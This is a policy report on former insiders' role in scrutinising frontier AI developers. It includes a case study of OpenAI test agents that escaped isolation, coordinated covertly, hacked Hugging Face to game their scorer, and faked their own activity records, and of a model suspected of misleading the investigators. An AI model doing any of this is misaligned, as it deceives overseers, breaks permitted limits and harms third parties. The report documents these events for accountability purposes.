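# The Role of Former Insiders in Outside Scrutiny of Frontier AI Developers

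## Former insiders and the bodies that scrutinise AI developers

A former insider is someone who used to work for, or sit on the board of, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, whether or not they chose to leave. These companies are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days. On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, urged a Senate subcommittee to make the industry far more transparent (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). At about the same time OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for speaking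 up or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

All three episodes bear on outside scrutiny, the examination of a developer by anyone it does not control, such as a regulator, a legislature, a court, a professional evaluator or a journalist. They could also lead readers to confuse former insiders with whistleblowers. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger, and many former insiders have never reported either. An engineer who leaves a developer for a government testing institute and never criticises her old employer is still a former insider, and she may well be more useful to the institute day to day than a famous dissenter would be.

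### What outsiders cannot see

A break-in during the summer of 2026 illustrates how little outsiders learn about what happens inside AI developers. In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Most of the evidence of what they had done beforehand was inside OpenAI. In August it emerged that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes members of Congress demanding urgent action to find out what had happened.

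OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. In their report, published in late August, the groups called their investigation brief. Kokotajlo told the Senate that there had been several rogue swarms, that METR could investigate only one of the incidents, and that it had six days on the premises. Public sources that September contained a fair amount of information about one incident and very little about the rest, and much of that information depended on OpenAI's decision to give outsiders access.

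Unreleased models are the most obvious part of what stays hidden. Developers use their newest systems internally before the public can, sometimes under looser controls. According to Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Someone testing only the released product could not detect that these safeguards were missing.

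AI companies' test results are hard to interpret from outside, even when the companies publish them. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended. But it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra (2026) also argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A person who worked on the training may know which tests the team was optimising for, which can change what a good score means.

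Evidence of internal debates, including who objected to a release, what they had seen and what answer they got, is held in chat messages and people's memories, and companies guard both. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack, its staff messaging system. Apollo Research's assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval. OpenAI also redacts confidential information before the assessors publish.

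Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI tells its critics that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems fair in judging that the partners are credible and that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but that the arrangement still falls short of the pledge.

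Companies can draw these lines themselves because the law, especially in the United States, leaves much of the choice to them. Tests before release, outside audits, registration and incident reporting would all give a government more information, but Bullock and Arnold (2025) observed in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the US had mostly not made them mandatory and was unlikely to do so soon. This had not changed much by November 2026. President Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had also declined to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act places binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

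Stricter disclosure rules would probably not make former insiders unnecessary. Securities trading is one of the most closely regulated businesses, yet the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers between 2012 and the middle of 2025. Bullock and Arnold, who cite those figures, are arguing for a whistleblower bill, but the comparison is reasonable. They argue that the people who built a model will often be the only ones with both the information and the expertise to recognise its dangers. This is often true but not always, since anyone with an account can probe a released model, and the victim of a hack has its own records.

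### Who does the scrutinising

The main US government body is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department. It develops tests for advanced AI systems and supports standards for them (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and reached early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) counted these agreements among the institute's first director's achievements. The administration has since renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research.

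Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests frontier models and has about eight times the budget. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. It is the unit of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Legislatures and courts know much less about AI than these bodies do, but they have stronger means of getting answers. A committee of Congress can question witnesses under oath and subpoena documents. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's records and question its employees, which sometimes uncovers emails that no voluntary arrangement would have produced. Both usually act late, after something has gone wrong or somebody has sued.

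Independent evaluators scrutinise developers from outside government. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and checks what developers say about their safety. Apollo Research and Redwood Research do related work. Developers have been giving these groups more work, and Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence. One worry is that evaluators need developers' permission to see anything internal. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also faced political attacks for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival.

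Journalists have no right of access and rely on people willing to talk to them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the OpenAI dismissals. Overseers have former insiders too, and two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect colleagues still in government.

### Four roles

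People who leave a frontier developer can help these bodies in several ways, and the way they choose affects what else they can do later.

One role for former insiders is to be technical witnesses, who give evidence on how a system or a company works. Lawyers distinguish fact witnesses, who report what they saw or heard, from expert witnesses, who offer opinions that their training qualifies them to give. Kokotajlo did some of each when he appeared in the Senate. He described his own experience when he explained that he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. But he left in 2024, so his remarks on the incidents of 2026 were the judgement of a well-informed outsider.

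Former insiders can also join an agency. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but dropped him within days. The department told The Daily Signal only that it had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). According to the Washington Post, as cited in Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, a company with which the administration was then in a legal fight.

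Others become independent evaluators. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and the testing effort he started there became METR, according to You On AI's *Paul Christiano*. The last role, public critic, requires no institution. Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), more than any evaluator's technical report is likely to reach.

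The roles of public critic and witness conflict. A critic who has told the public that AI may kill everyone has given opposing counsel plenty of material for cross-examination, and a judge or jury may come to see the critic as an advocate rather than a witness. Politicians can react in the same way. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

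Agency employees face a different limit, since ethics rules may require them to recuse themselves, or withdraw from matters in which they have a conflict of interest. A case about a recent employer is the standard example. In a large agency, a colleague can take over the case. But AI testing units are small and there are only a few frontier developers, so a former Anthropic scientist who is barred from working on Anthropic's models loses a good part of the work she came to do.

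Evaluators need a company's permission to work inside it and may want to be invited back, so they have a reason for discretion that a newspaper does not have. METR declined to comment to NPR on the OpenAI dismissals, although one of the three researchers had been its technical contact at the company and says his managers fired him over how he communicated with METR. This may have been ordinary discretion rather than concern about future access.

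### The revolving door

The movement of staff between an industry and its overseers has long been called the revolving door. Entry is a move from the industry to the overseer, and exit is the reverse. Christiano has done both. He joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and in September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which makes him an insider again. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted to help from within, and asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

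One can see a career like that as taking expertise where it is most needed, but it also raises the older worry of regulatory capture, in which a regulator habitually favours the industry it oversees over the public. Capture does not require corruption. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to write a harsh report, and one who came from a developer may share its assumptions about which risks are serious without noticing that they are assumptions. But an agency that hired nobody from the industry would have to take developers' explanations largely on trust, which can also lead to capture.

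All four roles share a difficulty. Former insiders know how a frontier developer works because they spent years there, and in those years they also made friends, took sides in disputes and earned shares. Vested equity, meaning shares or similar units that an employee has already earned, gives a former employee a direct interest in the company's fortunes, and that interest grows as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. Coxon gave up his equity, which removes that motive. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed have an obvious grievance against it, but two of them had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An investigator who excluded everyone with a grievance would lose some of the people who know most about the attack.

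Contracts can also make a witness's silence hard to interpret. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing a company's confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with information that is already public. In May 2024 it came out that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign very broad versions of both or lose their vested equity. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but as Bullock and Arnold point out, the law that had allowed it to propose them did not change.

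The law protects some reports from retaliation, depending on what the report contains, who receives it and what the person making it believes. These reports are called protected disclosures. Retaliation means any harm that someone suffers for making a report, such as dismissal, loss of equity, a lawsuit or blacklisting. A former employee who speaks to a Senate investigator and then says the same things to a reporter may therefore be protected for the first conversation but not the second.

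## Working out which facts only an insider can supply

To find out how much outside scrutiny depends on insiders, one can trace publicly known facts about developers to whoever revealed them first. The order matters because a company that confirms what a newspaper printed the week before has told the public very little. The Hugging Face breach is a good first case because a victim, a company, outside evaluators and unnamed employees each supplied part of the story, and most of the dates are on record.

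### How the Hugging Face breach came out

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a weekend intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. Staff had reconstructed the agents' movements from more than 17,000 logged events, and the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it could not tell whose model was responsible. It supposed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's restrictions or used a model whose weights anyone can download.

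OpenAI did not know either, according to the technical report it published in late August. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July staff investigating this found Hugging Face credentials in an online account that OpenAI's agents had been using for storage, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

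In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) objects that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. This is true, but it is weak evidence of concealment if OpenAI learned of the connection only the day before, though the history before July is harder to excuse.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them. One early note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity brought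 Artifactory down on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI told Artifactory's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The message board that agents used to organise the attack appeared on 8 July.

The public learned about these warning signs in August, after growing calls for a fuller account, which Forlini (2026) described on 24 July in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the agents had broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The technical report also disclosed the May sighting and the June decision to let the test run. In it, OpenAI concedes that some early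 signals could have triggered an earlier response, but maintains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time.

The warnings executives had received from their own staff came out last, and OpenAI was not the one to reveal them. On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, where the reporters say they had seen the messages and the workers say no extra security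 measures followed. OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

Members of Congress had already written to the company. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company's reply, dated 31 August, did not mention the two employees' warnings, and twenty House Democrats complained about the omission in a second letter in October.

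### What the outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that OpenAI let in, had more access to the agents' behaviour in this incident than any other outsider. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also had a copy of the message board and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

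The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Because of a flaw in the test, many had received hacking exercises that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some had also learned to fake parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found such fakes, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

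A former employee could not have supplied these findings, and probably no current employee could have either. The evidence was only a few weeks old. There was far too much of it for anyone to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, read most of it. They caught the model making errors and interpreting the agents' behavior too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

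OpenAI set most of the limits. It chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. The investigators could not run the unreleased model that had caused most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for datasets. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

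METR writes that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting in investigators affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims.

After both reports came out, critics were still asking why OpenAI had not had better monitoring and why it had not shut the test down when it discovered the message board (Fortune, 2026). These questions are about what people decided and why, and a transcript of an agent's reasoning does not show this. The emails that reporters saw in September provide part of the answer.

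### Who revealed what first

The same exercise works for other facts. The table below credits whoever first made the substance of a fact public, so a source gets the credit for what they told a journalist. Where a source is unnamed and the coverage does not show whether they still worked for the company, the entry is "unnamed". Each entry has to be a fact about conduct or about a company's systems, which excludes some well-known statements by former staff. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports a former researcher's allegation that OpenAI broke copyright law in training its models, which is a legal conclusion. Fortune (2025) covered a complaint by Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy lead, that the company was rewriting the history of its own caution, but he was mostly reinterpreting events that were already known.

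Most of the 2024 entries came from former insiders. Vox reported on OpenAI's exit contracts using former employees' accounts and documents. According to the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and some OpenAI staff believed it had done so without proper safety testing. He later told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person at any task) and only about 16 were left.

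The origin of the other 2024 entry is less clear. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) attributes this account to two people familiar with the incident. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had stolen no customer data and seemed to have no ties to a government, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

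The Decoder reports that in the summer of 2026, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that models under test ran on a system the company did not monitor by default. That autumn, METR relied on internal material in its assessments of Anthropic.

| Fact | Public since | First revealed by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit contracts put departing staff's vested equity at risk | May 2024 | Former insiders | Vox |
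| Microsoft tested a new Bing in India without what some OpenAI staff considered proper safety testing | June 2024 | Former insider | NZ Herald |
| A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 | July 2024 | Unnamed | The Star |
| About half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left | August 2024 | Former insider | Fortune |
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Victim | Hugging Face |
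| The agents were OpenAI's | July 2026 | Company | OpenAI |
| OpenAI did not monitor test runs by default | Summer 2026 | Unnamed | The Decoder |
| Agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems weeks earlier | August 2026 | Company | Axios |
| About 1,200 agents had cooperated, and some had faked their records | August 2026 | Evaluators with access | METR |
| Staff saw agents reach the internet in May, and a June alert did not stop the test | August 2026 | Company | OpenAI |
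| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki | September 2026 | Outside investigators | Koch |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | September 2026 | Company | NPR |
| Executives set aside staff warnings about weak monitoring | September 2026 | Current employees | The New York Times |
| Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than public evidence suggested | October 2026 | Evaluator with access | METR's review |
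| Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before | November 2026 | Evaluator with access | METR's assessment |

Companies revealed four of these fifteen facts, former insiders three, evaluators with access three, and unnamed sources two. A victim, a group of outside investigators and a pair of current employees revealed one each. Former insiders were therefore the first to reveal a fifth of the facts, or a third if both sets of unnamed sources had left their jobs. If the unnamed sources were insiders, current and former insiders who spoke without the company's permission revealed six of the fifteen.

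Some of these classifications could reasonably have gone the other way. The government websites count as a company disclosure because OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying the organisations affected, but newspapers were also pursuing the story. The two workers who described the warnings count as current employees because they were said to lack authorisation to speak publicly, which suggests they had not left. Seven of the fifteen facts also concern a single breach. If those seven were counted as one disclosure by the victim, former insiders would have revealed three of nine facts.

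All three disclosures credited to former insiders date from 2024, but former insiders are still important. The agents of 2026 left traces on other organisations' computers that victims and investigators could find, but an exit contract leaves no such traces, so outsiders need an insider to tell them about it.

The table's largest bias is that it contains only facts that somebody revealed. An attack on another company tends to come out eventually, while an email that an executive ignored may never do so. So the missing facts are probably disproportionately ones that only insiders know, and the table understates how much scrutiny depends on them. It also makes the companies look more forthcoming than they were. OpenAI gets credit for being first to reveal that the agents were its own, but by then Hugging Face had published its account and reported the attack to law enforcement, so OpenAI did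 not necessarily volunteer the information.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because former insiders attract more attention than their new facts warrant. When a group of current and former employees published an open letter in June 2024, Sherwood News said that anyone hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed, and that the test in India was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying article. This may be a little unfair, since the letter was mainly about the right to warn, but an investigator needs specifics. The table covers OpenAI far more thoroughly than Anthropic, and contains nothing on Google DeepMind.

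### The comparison with corporate fraud

Finance has a much better version of this exercise. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits, reasoning that lawyers sue so readily after bad news hits a share price that few known frauds at companies this large escape a suit. They removed cases that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for small sums, then used press reports and legal documents to identify who had brought each fraud to light.

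Employees revealed 17 per cent of the frauds. The media and industry regulators accounted for 13 per cent each, auditors for 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7 per cent. No single group could have exposed all the frauds, and the bodies with an official duty to catch fraud did rather badly. The paper also found that financial rewards mattered. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in industries without such rewards.

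On the closest comparable measure, which counts current and former staff together, the share in the AI table is four to six facts out of fifteen. One would expect a higher share in AI than in finance, since AI developers have no long-established regulator and few duties to publish information. But fifteen prominent facts are not a suitable sample for calculating a rate.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look hard at the companies they were taking on. By comparing how much fraud came to light at these companies with how much came to light elsewhere, the paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. The 17 per cent and the other 2010 figures therefore describe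 only who reveals the frauds that surface, and there may be twice as many that never do.

According to surveys, employees play a somewhat larger role in uncovering another kind of fraud, in which staff defraud their own employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips had uncovered 43 per cent of the cases its members investigated, and that just over half of the tips came from employees.

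### How long insider knowledge stays useful

Frontier developers now replace their leading models every few months, so someone who left such a company in 2024 may be a poor source for some kinds of knowledge but still an excellent one for others.

Documents stay useful the longest. An email from the spring of 2026 will still be evidence in 2030 of what an executive knew when it was written. It also matters less who produces the email, because an investigator who knows it exists can demand it from the company. Documents that describe how something works go out of date sooner. A safety procedure from last year is good evidence of what the procedure was then, but it may bear little relation to the current one.

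Witnessed events do not go out of date either, although memories of them fade. Kokotajlo spoke about the test in India about two years after it happened, but his account was still relevant to the important question of whether the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft ever slowed anything down. He thought it rarely did. The danger is treating an old event as a description of the present. His count of the remaining safety researchers was informative in August 2024, but nobody should rely on it now.

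Knowing where to look is often the most valuable thing a former insider can offer, but that knowledge can go out of date within months. For example, METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from an OpenAI search for signs of intrusion, so it left out many agents that had used the message board without obviously attacking anyone. On METR's third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the part of Artifactory that the agents had used and the letters "zz", which began their messages. An engineer who knew the system might have suggested a search like this on the first day.

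But if that engineer had left in June, their knowledge would have been out of date by August. After the breach, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment, changed how it isolated its agents and shut down the family of models involved. General lessons stay useful for longer, for example that resetting an agent's workspace can wipe its recent activity from the record. It seems reasonable to trust a former insider's specific guidance for a few months and general guidance for perhaps a couple of years, though nobody appears to have measured this.

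Knowledge of a particular model can become outdated even faster. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's public model at the time of the breach. By October the company had released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in its documentation as harder to monitor, according to Koch. A researcher who could have explained in June how far to trust a model's written reasoning would have had to work that out again for the new model.

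Informal norms, such as whom staff may talk to and which rules everyone ignores, are the hardest knowledge to get from outside because nobody writes them down. They can also change in a week. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the dismissed researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company had encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations, and complain that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal. OpenAI replies that its policies were clear all along. Even if OpenAI is right, people who left in August and in November would probably describe the company differently, and both accounts could be honest.

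An interviewer can address much of this by noting beside each claim which model or system it concerns and when the witness last had direct knowledge of the matter. That date may be earlier than the witness's departure, since people often lose access to a project long before they leave.

### What access without departures can replace

Resignations would matter less if evaluators and regulators could see enough for themselves. METR's work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best test so far of what a company's cooperation can achieve. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's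 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A former employee could have said that the monitoring was weak, but readers would have had to decide whether to believe it. METR could say so after seeing the examples, and it had no grievance against the company. When a company has made a definite claim and an evaluator can inspect the evidence for it, the evaluator's review is a better source than a departing employee.

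METR's second assessment, published on 5 November, concerned the pace of research at Anthropic. METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was doing more of the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, but it leaves readers relying on METR's word, much as they would otherwise have relied on an insider's. A government body with secure access could check the evidence without publishing it, which would be better than relying on the word of either METR or an insider.

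Companies also decide what evaluators may investigate. After the Hugging Face breach, METR set out what a full independent inquiry would involve, including tracing the agents' behaviour back to particular training runs and judging whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months. The investigation METR agreed with OpenAI left out those two questions but covered many of the others.

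The White House accord of September 2026 promises more regular outside checks. One of its four commitments is that each company will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and on 3 December Reuters reported a White House statement that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. President Trump called these voluntary commitments "morally binding", as Koch notes. Auditors could take over much of the routine checking, such as whether a company ran the tests it says it ran or fixed a flaw it says it fixed. Financial auditors have legal duties and full access to a company's books, yet they brought to light only a tenth of the frauds in the 2010 study, which is a reason for modest hopes. Auditors check what management presents to them, and that would not normally include two employees' emails about rushed testing.

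Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had the legal power to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access that includes source code. It can restrict a model's presence on the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for an incomplete or misleading answer. Neither METR nor an auditor under the accord has comparable powers. When a developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can use these powers to obtain much of the information that would otherwise have to be leaked.

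They still have gaps. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Europe's duty to report incidents may not have covered that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders are also least likely to notice a problem themselves when a model is internal.

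The Commission also has to know what to ask for, because a request for information under the Act must state its purpose and specify what the developer has to provide. The House Democrats' correspondence with OpenAI shows how not knowing about the most important documents can delay an inquiry. Their October letter, written after the emails had become public, asked the company eleven sets of questions and raised the warnings directly. A former employee could have saved them two months by telling them in August that such emails existed and roughly who had sent them to whom, without handing over any documents.

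## Establishing what a former employee may lawfully disclose

A former OpenAI employee who told Congress in August 2026 that the warning emails existed would have been passing on confidential information. Whether she could do so lawfully would depend on what she had signed, what kind of information it was, who received it and why she disclosed it. An agency or lawyer should settle these points before the first substantive conversation with a witness. A careless question can expose the witness to a lawsuit, and an investigator who hears something privileged may have to leave the case.

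### Before the first conversation

A first call should cover only the person's job, dates and paperwork. The paperwork includes the confidentiality agreement they signed on joining, any exit agreement, their equity grants and any later letter that released them from a term. It also includes the company documents that govern the equity, which are easy to forget but at OpenAI contained some of the harshest terms. Some agreements forbid a person from mentioning that the agreement exists, so the person's own lawyer should read everything first and tell the agency which subjects to avoid.

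The lawyer then sorts what the person knows by which restriction applies. How sensitive information feels is a poor guide to whether it can be disclosed. For example, a former employee may be free to share a damning opinion of the chief executive but not a routine diagram of a server cluster.

Under US law, whether a disclosure is lawful often depends on who receives it. Federal trade secret law does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a federal, state or local government body, so an agency that receives a secret faces little risk of liability under that law. An evaluator such as METR has no such exemption. If it acquires a secret knowing that the source broke a duty by disclosing it, the owner can sue both the evaluator and the source.

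Government lawyers usually do not need permission from the company's lawyers to contact a former employee. The American Bar Association's model rules require that permission for contact with some current employees but not with former ones, though each state has its own version of the rules.

Nobody should ask a witness to collect documents that an investigator can demand from the company. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a contract claim against a whistleblower who had copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's files, far more than she could have needed for her case.

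### What each restraint covers

Almost everyone who joins a frontier developer signs a non-disclosure agreement, which normally remains in force after they leave. It does not cover information that is already public, or the general skills a researcher takes from one job to the next. A former employee can therefore explain how developers commonly train models, or why a published test is easy to game, without breaking the agreement.

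Non-disparagement clauses are a bigger problem for a public critic than for a technical witness. Since 2022, California has barred employers from using these clauses to stop departing employees from disclosing workplace conduct that the employees reasonably believe is unlawful.

Threats to vested equity, by contrast, make people afraid to say things they have a right to say. The fear can outlast any actual threat. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his locked-up equity, which was a huge proportion of his net worth. OpenAI does not seem to have threatened him, but someone in his position may still hesitate to annoy the company.

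A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's architecture easily fits this definition. The fact that managers ignored a warning probably does not, since rivals would gain little from knowing it, but a contract may still make it confidential. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023), the criminal penalty is up to ten years in prison. The offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and either an intent to injure the owner or knowledge that the act will do so. A researcher who reports a danger for no gain is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted.

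Civil suits are a more realistic risk. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching eight xAI employees to steal trade secrets and source code, but a judge dismissed the case in February 2026 (Haider, 2026, *OpenAI CSO Slams Elon Musk's xAI's Trade Secret Case After Court Dismissal*).

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. The company owns the privilege, so a former employee cannot waive it. But the privilege protects only the communication, not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An engineer who saw a model escape its test environment can describe the escape, even if she later described it to company counsel. A court can also set the privilege aside when the client used the lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. An agency that receives a possibly privileged email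 should give it unread to a separate team of lawyers.

Export controls apply to some technical information about advanced chips and AI, and good motives are no defence. Sending controlled technology to a colleague in London is an export, and so is explaining it to a foreign citizen in California. Information that is already public is generally exempt. The rules for AI have changed several times, so the lawyer needs to check the version in force at the time of the disclosure.

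Classification matters only to people who worked on secret government projects, but it is the strictest restraint on them. They may discuss classified information only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know it. An official who realises that a conversation is approaching classified information should stop it and move it to a secure channel, such as the responsible inspector general.

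### How US law lets people talk to officials

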